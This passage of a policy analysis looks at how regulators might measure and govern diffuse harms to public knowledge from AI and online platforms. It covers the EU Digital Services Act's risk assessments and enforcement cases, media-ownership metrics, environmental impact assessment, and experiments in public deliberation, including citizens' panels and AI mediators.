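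The method has a weakness similar to the one in the bird experiment. A cost of €2 per person a year seems small beside almost any worthy aim, so an official could use it to justify a hundred rules in turn. The method works only when officials also estimate how much difference the rule would make and people agree on which outcome is better. Nearly everyone would prefer answers they can check, but people who disagree about whether forty similar traffic papers are a loss cannot agree on a break-even point for preventing them.

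### When a proxy holds up

The Diversity Index and KEK's calculation both failed where they converted between media. The FCC said that Nielsen's survey helped it establish an "exchange rate" between newspapers, television and other media, and KEK's two-thirds weight for newspapers served the same purpose. The figures they converted, such as the number of stations in Altoona or ProSiebenSat.1's audience, were much easier to defend. A single index of epistemic harm would need similar rates between lost trust, lost skill and lost variety, and a company that disliked the result would attack those rates first.

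A simple count can still mislead when the technology it was designed for changes. The FCC also caps the share of American households that one company's television stations may reach. In 2003 it kept a rule that counted ultra-high-frequency stations at half their reach because their analogue signals were weaker. Full-power stations switched to digital broadcasting in 2009, which removed that disadvantage, but the FCC kept the discount until 2016 and restored it in 2017. Within weeks the broadcaster Sinclair agreed to buy its rival Tribune. Together they would have reached about 72% of households, but the discount legally reduced the official figure to about 45%, so they needed to sell far fewer stations to get under the 39% cap. The deal collapsed in 2018 after the FCC ordered a hearing on whether Sinclair had misled it about those sales.

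A rule requiring AI answers to cite sources would encourage the same behaviour. A company could comply by attaching links that do not support the answer, and a regulator that counted links would record an improvement. Checking whether a random sample of links support the claims they accompany would cost more but be harder to game.

Opening a number to criticism before using it also helps. The Arrow and Solow panel published its conditions, so later researchers knew which tests they had to pass and critics knew where to look for failures. The FCC did not publish its index until it had written the rules, and it learned about the community college station from its opponents. It also matters how much depends on the number. The panel recommended surveys only as a starting point for a court, which could hear other evidence before deciding what a polluter owed. The FCC called its index a tool that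 informed its judgement, but the court reviewing the rules could find no other support for the limits when the index failed.

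## Does it help to require risk assessments without a metric?

A regulator that cannot justify a numerical limit on a harm can still order companies to look for the harm, describe it and try to reduce it. The European Union has done this since 2023 under the Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms and search engines. The strictest duties fall on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Act sets no numerical limit on damage to public debate.

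### What the Act requires

Every year, a company that runs such a service must identify and assess the systemic risks that arise from the service's design, operation and use. The risks fall into four groups: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; and harm to health, children and well-being, including gender-based violence. Before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical effect on these risks, the company must assess it too. It must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it identifies, while protecting freedom of expression. The European Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

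Outsiders are supposed to check a company's risk assessments. Each year, independent auditors hired by the company give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. Approved researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, and the company must publish its assessments and audits. According to DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?*, the purpose is to narrow the gap between what platforms know and what regulators and the public know.

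The Digital Services Act's wording suits diffuse epistemic harm much better than the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. It covers foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse, whether or not anyone intended them or they are specific to the most advanced models, and its threshold is based on reach instead of computing power. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025) conclude in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act. Their criteria include collective harms that exceed the sum of the individual ones, which describes the forty traffic papers well. If a search engine led officials in all forty cities to the same three remedies, its owner could not argue that the Digital Services Act's wording excludes the effect.

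### What the companies reported

Companies published their first assessments in November 2024 and a second set a year later. Reich and Calabrese (2025) reviewed the first set's coverage of civic discourse for two campaigning networks, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD). Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* (2026) found little progress in the second set. Companies still blamed the risks mainly on "bad actors", such as foreign governments and networks of fake accounts. They wrote about election disinformation but very little about the loss of varied viewpoints or about people who stop speaking up. They acknowledged that their ranking systems and payments to creators could affect debate, but seldom examined how.

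The reviewers rated five companies from very weak to very strong. They asked whether each company had examined its own design, how broadly it understood civic discourse, whether outsiders could judge its remedies, and how openly it described its staff and consultations.

| Company | Own design | Breadth | Judging the remedies | Staff and consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Weak | Weak | Very weak | Weak |
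| Google | Weak | Limited | Weak | Limited |
| LinkedIn | Limited | Weak | Weak | Limited |
| TikTok | Limited | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| X | Limited | Limited | Weak | Weak |

No company scored above "Limited", the middle of the scale. The most damaging finding, in the third column, is that companies listed many measures but gave no starting figures or results, so readers could not tell whether any had worked. The ratings may be harsh, because both networks want platforms redesigned and chose their own benchmarks, but anyone can check whether a report gives starting figures.

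If "very weak" counts as one point and "very strong" as five, X ties with Google and LinkedIn for the highest total, at 10 out of 20. The reviewers praised X's report as well structured and unusually clear about people who fall silent or see only one side of an argument. Yet Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok, its built-in chatbot. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". In late 2025 and early 2026, users generated at least 23,000 such images with Grok, by the count Vergnolle cites. A good report is therefore weak evidence of how well a company controls its risks, especially when the company decides which of its products to include.

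The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, must publish a yearly overview of the main risks and of best practice in reducing them. Its second overview, European Board for Digital Services (2026), draws on reports from 23 platforms and two search engines. Like the first, it does not call any measure "best" or even "good", and it states that it is not guidance on how to comply. The Polish regulator's summary, UKE's *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks* (2025), nevertheless said that the first overview presented effective measures. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a research critique of that overview, recommends that the Board examine the reports instead of summarising them. Liberties and EPD fear that companies will take the Board's silence as a sign that it is willing to wait.

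The Board's chapter on civic discourse covers false voting dates, harassment of candidates and foreign interference. The Board lists the audits among its sources, but this chapter attributes its findings to companies and civil-society groups and cites no audit. One of the chapter's five illustrative quotations comes from a pornographic website. The most relevant evidence on AI came from Democracy Reporting International, a group that works on elections, which told the Board that several chatbots had invented facts about candidates and voting rules in reply to basic questions, and that none consistently sent people to the electoral authorities. The Board mentions the narrowing of debate only in passing, under public security, where it remarks that recommendation systems may reduce people's exposure to varied sources.

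Companies had a reason to interpret the duty this way, since outsiders are to blame for networks of fake accounts and a company can count how many it removes. TikTok reported removing six covert networks in 2024 that targeted Romanians. Without an official metric, companies could choose what to count. Others had offered alternatives. Six months before the first assessments became public, *Systemic Risk in Digital Services* (2024), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, proposed benchmarks for judging how platforms manage election risks.

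### What the Commission has enforced

| Case | Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| X | Verification badges, advertising records, researchers' access to data | €120 million fine in December 2025; X is challenging it in court |
| Temu | Assessment of illegal products | Breach found in May 2026 |
| TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary finding of breach in February 2026 |
| TikTok | Repeated recommendation of similar videos | Preliminary finding of breach in November 2026 |
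| TikTok | Romanian presidential election | Under investigation since December 2024 |
| X | Grok | Under investigation |

The Commission has not yet made a final decision that a company failed to assess or reduce a risk to civic discourse. Its fine against X, the first penalty under the Act, was for transparency violations. X had sold "verified" badges without meaningful checks, kept poor public records of its advertisements and obstructed researchers who wanted public data. The transparency duties are specific enough that an official can simply check whether a company has complied. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to correct the violations, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

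The decision against Temu, a Chinese online marketplace, was the first to rest on the duty to assess risks. The Commission concluded that Temu had not properly analysed the danger of illegal products reaching its customers. Officials could show this without a numerical threshold because they had evidence from outside the company's report. Test purchases they commissioned turned up unsafe baby toys and small electronics, while Temu's assessment relied on general information about the industry. The same approach could work for a chatbot. An official could ask it for a paper on traffic congestion forty times and compare the drafts with what the developer had reported about the variety of the chatbot's answers.

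The election case shows how hard enforcement is without such a test. In November 2024, Călin Georgescu, an independent candidate, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election. Romanian authorities sent the Commission classified documents describing a large disinformation campaign on TikTok, amplified by automated accounts, and the Constitutional Court annulled the result. The Commission opened its case that December. In October 2026, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told Romanian journalists that the inquiry was continuing and now drawing evidence from other European elections, according to Agerpres' *TikTok riscă amenzi de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri* (2026). By then, the winner of Romania's new election had been president for more than a year.

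The two preliminary findings against TikTok may matter more for gradual harms. In February the Commission objected to features such as endless scrolling, which it thinks can put users into "autopilot mode". *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false". The November finding concerns the "rabbit hole" effect, in which the app keeps recommending similar videos based on what a user has watched. Newsring's *TikTok riscă amendă de 6% din cifra de afaceri pentru practici periculoase* (2026) describes it as the first time the Commission has found that a social network's recommendation system may break the law. The finding is about repeated harmful content, so it would not cover a feed of sensible videos on one topic. But it treats a pattern as the problem, even though each video might be unobjectionable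 on its own. TikTok can still respond before the Commission decides.

### ChatGPT comes under the Act

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, three and a half times the threshold (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026). ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in the Act's strictest category (Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*). Other chatbots can come under the same duties as part of a designated service. Vergnolle argues that Grok should have appeared in X's reports for this reason, either as part of X or as a related system.

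OpenAI has until the end of December to comply, so there is no assessment to judge yet. The public may wait much longer to see one. The first companies under the Act assessed their risks in August 2023, and their reports appeared 15 months later, after the auditors had finished. With the same interval, OpenAI's first report would appear in the spring of 2028.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many of the questions that the designation raises to be answered only through supervision. One that matters for public knowledge is how the duties apply when a user is not searching. The Digital Services Act defines a search engine as a service that searches websites in response to a query. An official who asks ChatGPT when a road opened is plainly using a search engine, but one who asks it to draft a traffic paper may not be, although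 the draft could have more influence on what residents read.

Access to data could be the most valuable result, because the companies hold most of the records that researchers lack. A researcher could now ask OpenAI for anonymized data on how often people in the EU request help with public documents and how varied the suggestions are. OpenAI could object that this would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, and a national regulator would then have to decide. X's fine suggests that some companies will resist even requests for public data.

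### The censorship dispute

Critics argue that the Act leads companies to suppress lawful speech without an official order. Because "negative effects on civic discourse" is vague and the fines are large, a cautious company will remove or demote a post that might cause trouble, and its author will have no government decision to challenge. Companies often apply one set of rules worldwide, so Americans could lose speech that their constitution protects.

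The critics gained a good example in August 2024, hours before Elon Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X, which Musk owns. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner in charge of the Act, published a letter reminding Musk of X's duties under it. The Commission said that Breton had not agreed the letter's timing or wording with its president. In December 2025 the US State Department imposed visa bans on Breton and on four people from groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation, accusing them of pressing American companies to censor.

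In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to the EU's General Court to support X's challenge to its fine. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the department accused the Commission of trying to reach American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". Regnier replied that the EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens, and that the court would decide on the evidence. The jurisdictional argument seems weak for X itself, which has these duties only because so many people in the EU use it. The fine is also a poor example of censorship, because X can correct its badges, advertising records and data access without removing any post.

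The Board's second overview addresses the speech objection more directly, warning that civic discourse is not a "catch-all" category for speech that makes debate unpleasant and that tolerating opposing views is part of political life. Some of the groups the Board consulted regard hiding political content as itself a risk to civic discourse. A company could therefore, at least in principle, also fail in its duty by removing too much.

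This answers the charge that the law requires censorship, but not the charge that it allows officials to encourage it. Regnier told the Romanian journalists that the Commission does not mind who wins elections and only wants to ensure that the result is the citizens' choice. He also said that it would of course prefer "a European party". Most officials have political preferences, and it is more honest to admit them. But the Commission's preference is a reason for care, because the Commission also interprets this vague duty. A numerical standard would protect companies better, because a company that met it could ignore a commissioner's letter.

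### An older duty: environmental impact assessment

Governments have more than fifty years' experience with a similar duty. The US National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, requires federal agencies to study the effects of any major action that would significantly affect the environment, and the alternatives to it, before they approve it. Most countries have since adopted something similar. The American law does not limit the damage an agency may accept. In a 1989 case about a proposed ski resort in Washington State, the Supreme Court said that the Forest Service could approve the resort even if the entire local mule deer herd would be lost, provided it had properly considered the loss first.

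Researchers have generally found that assessments seldom stop projects but often change them. In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), the political scientist Serge Taylor studied the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers. Both had to hire ecologists and other specialists to write the assessments, who then argued for changes within the agencies. Their colleagues had reason to listen because environmental groups could sue over a poor assessment.

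Agencies also change projects to avoid a full assessment, which took four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018 and typically ran to hundreds of pages. If an agency adds enough safeguards to bring the expected damage below "significant", it can write a much shorter document. Fewer than 1% of federal actions now go through the full process. The legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen considered these added safeguards a real benefit of the law, but complained in 2002 that agencies rarely checked whether they had worked. When Paul Culhane and colleagues checked the forecasts for 29 projects in the 1980s, they found few that were clearly wrong, but many that were too vague to test.

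The law has been weakest on effects that depend on other people's decisions. In 2025 the Supreme Court considered a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. The assessment was more than 3,600 pages long, but environmental groups objected that it did not fully examine the extra drilling at one end of the line or the extra refining at the other. The Court ruled that the agency did not have to study those effects, because they came from separate projects, and told judges to defer to agencies on such questions. An AI company could similarly argue that each city's traffic policy is the city's own decision. The European law supports that argument less, because it expressly covers risks from how people use a service.

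### Information, changed conduct or paperwork

The Digital Services Act has so far produced mostly paperwork on civic discourse. Companies' risk assessments have become more polished but no easier to check, and the only election case described here is unresolved after two years. The duty to assess risks has worked better where someone could compare a company's report with independent evidence, as officials did with Temu's products and Vergnolle did with Grok. Even a bad report was useful in these cases, because it committed the company to claims that others could disprove.

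The environmental record suggests two reasons why platforms' conduct has changed so little. First, a platform must write the same report every year however well it behaves, whereas an American agency can avoid a full environmental assessment by improving its project. Second, environmental groups can challenge a poor assessment in court themselves, but enforcement of the largest platforms' risk duties depends mainly on the European Commission, which has a few dozen services to supervise and faces a hostile American government. The European duty does have the advantage of recurring, so platforms could report each year whether the previous year's measures worked, while a dam's assessment ends when the agency approves the dam.

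The Commission could require companies to report some of the same figures every year without deciding how much harm is too much. An AI service, for example, could report how many different remedies its answers offer for the same public problem, and readers could argue over whether the number is too low. Companies would then have a reason to avoid a noticeable drop, although they might also pad their answers with remedies that nobody would seriously consider. Such a rule would also be easier to defend against the charge of censorship than the present duty, which requires companies to reduce whatever negative effects they or the Commission have in mind.

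## Does public deliberation settle disputed risks?

If OpenAI reported each year how many remedies for traffic congestion ChatGPT offers, somebody would still have to decide how many are enough. The risk governance framework recommends structured discussion among those with a stake in questions like this, on which people's values differ. Governments have held such discussions about pollution, gene technology and climate policy for decades, and AI companies have recently begun to hold discussions of their own.

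### How a deliberation runs

Suppose one of the forty cities wants to know whether residents mind that its public papers resemble every other city's. It writes to 10,000 households picked at random. Perhaps 400 people volunteer, and a computer draws 50 of them so that the panel matches the city's mix of ages, incomes, education and districts. Organisers call this selection by lot "sortition". The city pays the members so that people who cannot afford to lose a weekend's wages do not drop out.

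Next, members read briefing material checked by advisers with opposing views, and question experts and campaigners in person. They then talk in groups of seven or eight, each with a trained facilitator who keeps the discussion on the subject and stops the most confident members from doing all the talking. After several meetings, the panel votes on recommendations and publishes them with its reasons, including those of dissenting members. Finally, the council responds. It may have promised to adopt the recommendations, to answer each one publicly, or only to read them.

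Organisers of public deliberation usually hope for better knowledge, a fairer procedure and a decision that people accept. *Inclusive Risk Governance* (Renn and Schweizer, 2008) divides the organisers' task into inclusion (who takes part and what they may raise) and closure (how some options are selected and others rejected). Closure becomes harder as a process includes more viewpoints.

Renn and Schweizer also describe several ideas of what participation is for. On a functionalist view, its purpose is to gather knowledge and values that officials lack. On what they call a neo-liberal view, its purpose is to find out what well-informed people want and seek a bargain that benefits everyone or lets the winners compensate the losers. On a deliberative view, which draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, a decision is legitimate if everyone affected could accept it after a fair contest of arguments.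 Each aim needs different participants. Fifty residents drawn by lot can tell a council what informed people think of its papers, but they can't strike a bargain on behalf of publishers or AI companies. Delegates from those groups could bargain, but nobody would speak for residents who belong to no organisation.

### What systematic studies found

The US National Research Council, which advised the federal government on science, reviewed the evidence in *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008). It concluded that participation, when agencies do it well, improves their environmental decisions and makes the people affected more likely to see those decisions as legitimate. Its chapter *The Effects of Public Participation* adds that a participatory process can also turn out worse than a less participatory one.

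The broadest dataset in the review covers 239 environmental cases. Researchers rated fewer than a quarter of the public meetings and hearings as highly successful, compared with more than 90% of the negotiations and mediations. But they noted that intensive processes sometimes reach agreement by leaving out participants or ignoring issues, so the people involved can judge a process more favourably than outsiders do. Much of the other evidence comes from participants' own ratings, and people tend to think well of a project they have spent months on. Researchers who study participation may also already favour it, according to the review.

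One experiment in the review isolates the effect of participation on acceptance. Joseph Arvai gave 378 people the same information about a NASA decision to use a nuclear generator in space. Some read that experts had made the decision, and others that the public had actively participated. The second group supported the decision more, although both groups ranked the risks similarly. Participation can therefore make a decision more acceptable without changing how people see the danger. This is the framework's goal when values conflict, but it also means that an agency could gain support by merely claiming to have consulted people.

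Deliberative polls give better evidence of learning. The political scientist James Fishkin and colleagues interviewed random samples of people, gave them balanced briefings, held facilitated discussions, and interviewed them again. Some studies included a control group that did not deliberate. Participants learned facts and changed their opinions, and those who learned most changed most. They did not reach consensus, and groups were as likely to become more polarised as less. But people's rankings of the options became more consistent with one another.

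That consistency can solve a problem Stirling raised about adding up views. In the earlier example, publishers, teachers and town councillors ranked the loss of trust, skills and variety so differently that their majority views produced no overall order. Suppose discussion persuades the councillors to put skills ahead of trust. Two groups now rank skills above trust, two rank skills above variety, and two rank variety above trust, so the majority's order is skills, variety, trust. The three groups still disagree about which loss is worst. Officials could use that order to decide what to protect first, but discussion does not guarantee such a change of mind.

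### Do negotiated rules save time and lawsuits?

American agencies usually publish a draft rule, invite comments and then issue a final version. In negotiated rule-making, they first bring companies, campaigners and other affected groups together to agree on the draft. Supporters promised that this would speed up rule-making and reduce lawsuits, but *Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) found that it did neither.

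Federal agencies had used it for only 35 of the 47,603 final rules they issued between 1983 and 1996. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), its heaviest user, had completed twelve. The figures in *Assessing Consensus* allow a comparison with the agency's other rules:

| | Negotiated EPA rules | Other EPA rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to finish | 1,013 days, or 1,129 with three rules still pending | 1,108 days |
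| Share that ended in court | 6 of 12 (50%) | 26% of all rules; 35% of significant rules under two major laws |

Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation provokes lawsuits. If each had a 35% chance of being challenged, six or more would be challenged about one time in five. But supporters had claimed that negotiation cut the rate of challenges from 80% to 20%. The 80% figure came from rough estimates in officials' speeches, and the true rate for ordinary rules was never nearly that high.

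Car makers, oil companies, producers of renewable fuels and environmental groups negotiated the outline of a rule on cleaner petrol, but their agreement did not prevent lawsuits. Within ten days of the final rule's publication in 1994, the American Petroleum Institute and Texaco went to court over a provision that would have made refiners' data public. An association of tanker-truck companies then sued too. It was not represented in the negotiations, and the rule made its members liable for the quality of fuel they only carried.

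Philip Harter, a lawyer who had championed negotiated rulemaking, accused Coglianese of measuring time wrongly and treating all lawsuits alike, and argued that negotiated rules were better in any case. Coglianese replied in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001) that Harter had no credible evidence for this last claim. Freeman and Langbein defend negotiation on other grounds. They argue that it is better at producing information, learning and trust, and that participants find its rules more legitimate. Langbein's interviews with 152 participants support them, since negotiated rules scored better than conventional ones on 13 of 15 measures. Negotiated rules scored worse on cost to the participant's own organisation, and both kinds ended in court equally often. Negotiation therefore seems to satisfy participants without settling the wider dispute.

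Coglianese also objects to making consensus the goal. The Belfer Center's *Is Consensus an Appropriate Basis for Regulatory Policy?* summarises six problems: groups choose questions they can solve over important ones, write vaguely, settle for the least that everyone will accept, use up time and money, raise unrealistic expectations and create new disputes. If a panel on AI and public debate had to agree unanimously, it might declare that chatbots should respect diverse views, a rule too vague for any company to break. A panel that reports its votes can reach more definite conclusions, and officials remain answerable for the decision.

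### GM Nation?

In 2003 the British government sponsored a national debate on whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially, amid a wider European dispute. Activists had been destroying trial plots, and the "mad cow" epidemic had damaged trust in official science. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005), written by the debate's official evaluators, describes its design. Organisers first held nine small workshops so that ordinary people could influence which questions the debate covered. Over six weeks that summer, about 20,000 people attended hundreds of open meetings, and 36,553 questionnaires came back. As a check on these volunteers, ten closed groups with a total of 77 members of the public met twice, two weeks apart, and did their own research in between.

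Responses at the meetings and in the questionnaires were strongly hostile to GM crops. But in the evaluators' own opinion survey, 36% of respondents opposed GM food, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). Anyone could attend a meeting, and people with strong opinions were more likely to do so. Even so, an opposition spokesman told Parliament that the debate had shown that 90% of the public opposed commercial GM crops.

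In a UK study on GMOs, the 77 people in the closed groups were more open-minded at first but became more hostile as they learned more. Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* also reports widespread mistrust of the government and the companies involved. An agency that briefs people on a technology may not win them over.

In March 2004 the government agreed in principle to one GM maize, subject to conditions, and opposed the GM beet and oilseed rape it had tested. The environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, based these decisions on field trials of the crops' effects on farmland wildlife (Hansard, 2004). Asked why the government had held the public debate, she replied that its proposers had never intended a referendum. Rowe and colleagues judge that the debate had a minor influence on policy. Bayer, the only company with permission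 to grow the maize, dropped its plan to grow it within weeks because government constraints made it "economically non viable", according to CORDIS's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK*. Opponents of the crops got most of what they wanted, but the debate contributed little to that outcome.

The evaluators also criticise the organisers for not clearly stating the debate's purpose. The evaluators received the list of objectives only after the first workshop, and found most of them too vague to measure. Because the purpose was unclear, campaigners could treat the debate as a vote, while ministers treated it as background information.

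### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria are small structures that supply cells with energy and carry a few genes of their own. Mothers can pass on faults in those genes, which can cause fatal illness. Mitochondrial donation combines the parents' main genetic material with healthy mitochondria from another woman's egg, so the child inherits DNA from three people. British clinics could not legally use the technique until Parliament approved specific regulations.

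The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, the British regulator of fertility clinics, consulted the public on mitochondrial donation in 2012 and 2013. It ran workshops in three cities, each meeting twice, a survey of nearly 1,000 people, open meetings, a patients' group and an open questionnaire that drew more than 1,800 responses. Workshop participants and survey respondents leaned in favour, but most questionnaire respondents were opposed. The regulator told ministers that there was general support for the technique if it was safe enough and closely regulated. Critics accused it of playing down the largest group of responses. When the government later consulted on draft regulations, most responses were again opposed.

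The House of Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128 in February 2015, and the House of Lords followed. Doctors in Newcastle announced in July 2025 that eight babies had been born after the treatment. Some churches and campaigners still object, but the policy has lasted.

This dispute was easier to close than the one over crops, partly because the question was narrow, a trusted regulator would license each use, and families with a terrible disease stood to benefit. The consultation was not binding, but everyone knew that Parliament would decide and that members could vote by conscience. Officials could choose which responses to emphasise, however, which is less reassuring. In both British cases, people who volunteered their views were more hostile than a sample of the public. The regulator could have avoided some suspicion by announcing beforehand how it would weigh a survey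 against a questionnaire.

### The French Citizens' Convention on Climate

After protests over a fuel tax, the French government chose 150 citizens by lot and asked them how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. They met over seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020, heard from experts and produced 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to Parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations.

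President Macron immediately rejected three of the proposals from France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, including a tax on dividends and a motorway speed limit of 110 kilometres an hour. Ministers and legislators then weakened many of the others. The citizens wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the climate law of August 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours. A plan to write climate protection into the constitution failed because the two houses of Parliament could not agree on the wording. When the members met again in February 2021, they rated the government's treatment of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average, but they rated the contribution of citizens' conventions to democracy 7.7.

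Some of the weakening was defensible. About three-quarters of French people in one poll opposed the lower speed limit, and unlike the convention's members, they hadn't spent seven sessions studying emissions. Elected legislators also have good reason to reject a promise a president makes on their behalf. Macron's mistake was to promise something only others could deliver. The National Research Council's report, as quoted in FAS's *Public Participation in Environmental Decisionmaking*, advises agencies to invite the public only if the agencies have a "commitment to use the process to inform their actions". A promise to answer every proposal in writing, with reasons, would have been weaker, but Macron could have kept it.

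### Citizens' panels on AI

Taiwan offers the most successful example concerning AI. In March 2024 its digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 phone numbers and selected about 450 volunteers who together resembled the population. They spent a day deliberating online in groups of about ten, on a Stanford University platform with an automated moderator. The subject was information integrity, and much of the discussion was about fraudulent advertisements, many of which used AI-made images of celebrities to recommend investments. Participants strongly supported making online platforms verify who pays for advertisements and share liability for victims' losses. In July 2024 the legislature passed an anti-fraud law with both measures.

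The legislature did not have to follow the assembly's recommendations, but the law that followed is binding on platforms. Nobody can say how much the assembly contributed, since scams were already a political embarrassment and ministers wanted a law anyway. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, often presents the assembly as a model for other countries, and is a co-author of the draft by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, which recommends similar methods.

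The subject also made agreement easier, because a fraud has a victim and a sum of money, and almost everybody condemns it. In 2022 Taiwan's communications regulator had proposed a broader law on online platforms, with powers over false information, and shelved it after critics called it censorship. Most of the disagreement about public knowledge is over laws like that one. The assembly helped with the question of who should pay for an acknowledged wrong, so it offers only limited evidence about cases where people disagree on whether there is a harm at all.

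AI companies have run exercises of their own:

| Exercise | Participants | What the company did with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Meta and Stanford, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Published it, with no duty to follow it |
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Trained an experimental model; later adopted one principle |
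| OpenAI, 2025 | More than 1,000 people in several countries | Changed parts of its specification for model behaviour |

Meta's forum most resembled a citizens' panel, with briefings, small groups and questions to experts. Participants discussed, among other things, whether chatbots should use past conversations to personalise answers. Anthropic's participants proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. Their rules overlapped by roughly half with the company's own, and a model trained on the participants' rules showed less social bias with no loss of ability in language or mathematics. Anthropic later adopted one of these rules, on respect for people with disabilities, for its Claude models.

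These exercises produced useful ideas, but the companies chose the questions, the methods and which answers to use. The National Research Council's report calls the power to define the questions critical. Flattery, for example, keeps users coming back, so a company has a reason not to ask a panel whether to reduce it. A regulator could set the questions instead and require the company to reply publicly. A company could also promise beforehand to adopt any proposal that wins, say, 70% support, or publish its reasons for refusing.

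### AI as mediator

Facilitators are expensive, which keeps panels small and rare. Google DeepMind researchers tested a cheaper substitute, the Habermas Machine, with more than 5,000 people in Britain and published the results in *Science* in 2024. About five people each write an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. One AI model drafts several group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system uses those predictions to choose the drafts likely to win the broadest support. The group ranks these drafts and criticises the winner, and the system writes a revised version.

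Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose afterwards by about eight percentage points on average. The gains also appeared in a virtual assembly of 200 people representative of the British population. In the researchers' analysis, the revised statements incorporated criticisms from minorities rather than simply repeating the majority view.

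The experiments did not feed into any decision. Participants never talked to one another, so they could not ask each other why they disagreed, which is where much of the learning in a panel comes from. The system does not check facts, so if five people share a misconception, its statement may express that misconception clearly and win their approval. Because it looks for wording that people will endorse, it also risks telling them what they want to hear, as a flattering chatbot does. It would be more useful for summarising a discussion that people have already had than for replacing it.

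### Consultations full of AI-written text

Most governments consult far more often by inviting written comments than by convening panels. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that the effort of writing a comment used to limit submissions to a number officials could read. Even without AI, activists sent local officials so many records requests after the 2020 US election that places such as Maricopa County, Arizona, had to take staff away from running elections. AI lets one person overload an office with thousands of different, sensible letters.

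In 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used an early language model to submit 1,001 comments on a proposed change to health insurance in Idaho, more than half of all the comments officials received. He then told the officials and withdrew the comments. In a test, people could not tell samples of them from human comments. In a 2017 consultation by the US Federal Communications Commission on internet regulation, investigators later found that nearly 18 million of more than 22 million comments were fake. Most of the fake comments did not require advanced AI.

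Detecting AI text would not solve the problem. Suppose a city receives 10,000 comments, of which AI wrote 2,000, and software catches 80% of the AI comments but wrongly flags 5% of the others.

0.80 × 2,000 = 1,600 AI comments flagged

0.05 × 8,000 = 400 human comments flagged

One in five flagged comments comes from a resident who wrote it without help, and the software misses 400 AI comments. Many of the other flagged comments may express the honest views of real people, such as residents who used AI because they write poorly in the city's language. If the city rejected every flagged comment, it would exclude these people too.

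Checking identities helps against impostors, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues identify a problem that remains even when every comment comes from a real resident. Officials have long treated a careful, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer knows and cares about the subject. Once anybody can produce one in a minute with AI, officials may mistake a passing irritation for a deep concern. Letting AI sort the comments doesn't solve the problem, because sorting mistakes affect whose views reach a human reader. The British government has tested a tool called Consult, which groups responses by theme. Such a tool could save staff months of work, but it might put a lone question about housing under "other", where staff could overlook it.

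An office under pressure may charge fees, lengthen its forms or offer a paid fast track, all of which favour well-funded groups. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues prefer to change how people take part. On a platform such as Polis, which Taiwan has used since the 2010s, people vote on short statements, and the software groups people with similar opinions and highlights statements that win support across groups. A thousand versions of the same letter count for little on such a platform. Panels drawn by lot are also hard to flood, since the organisers choose the participants. Both remedies need proof of personhood, a credential that shows an account belongs to one real person, ideally without revealing which one.

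Officials could also make better use of existing consultations by listing the distinct arguments, answering each one once and ignoring how many letters repeat it. They can ignore the count because a consultation is not a vote, and doing so makes mass letters pointless as a show of numbers. This works less well when somebody uses AI to invent thousands of different arguments, because a person then has to judge which deserve an answer.

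### When the panel shares the problem

Deliberation about harm to public knowledge has a weakness: it relies on the knowledge it is supposed to protect. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues draw on the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who argues that groups decide well when their members bring different perspectives. Suppose ten years of chatbot use have taught a city's residents the same three remedies for traffic congestion. Fifty residents chosen by lot will differ in age, income and district, but may still propose only those three remedies. They could hold a fair and thorough discussion and agree unanimously without ever asking why so many jobs are so far from housing.

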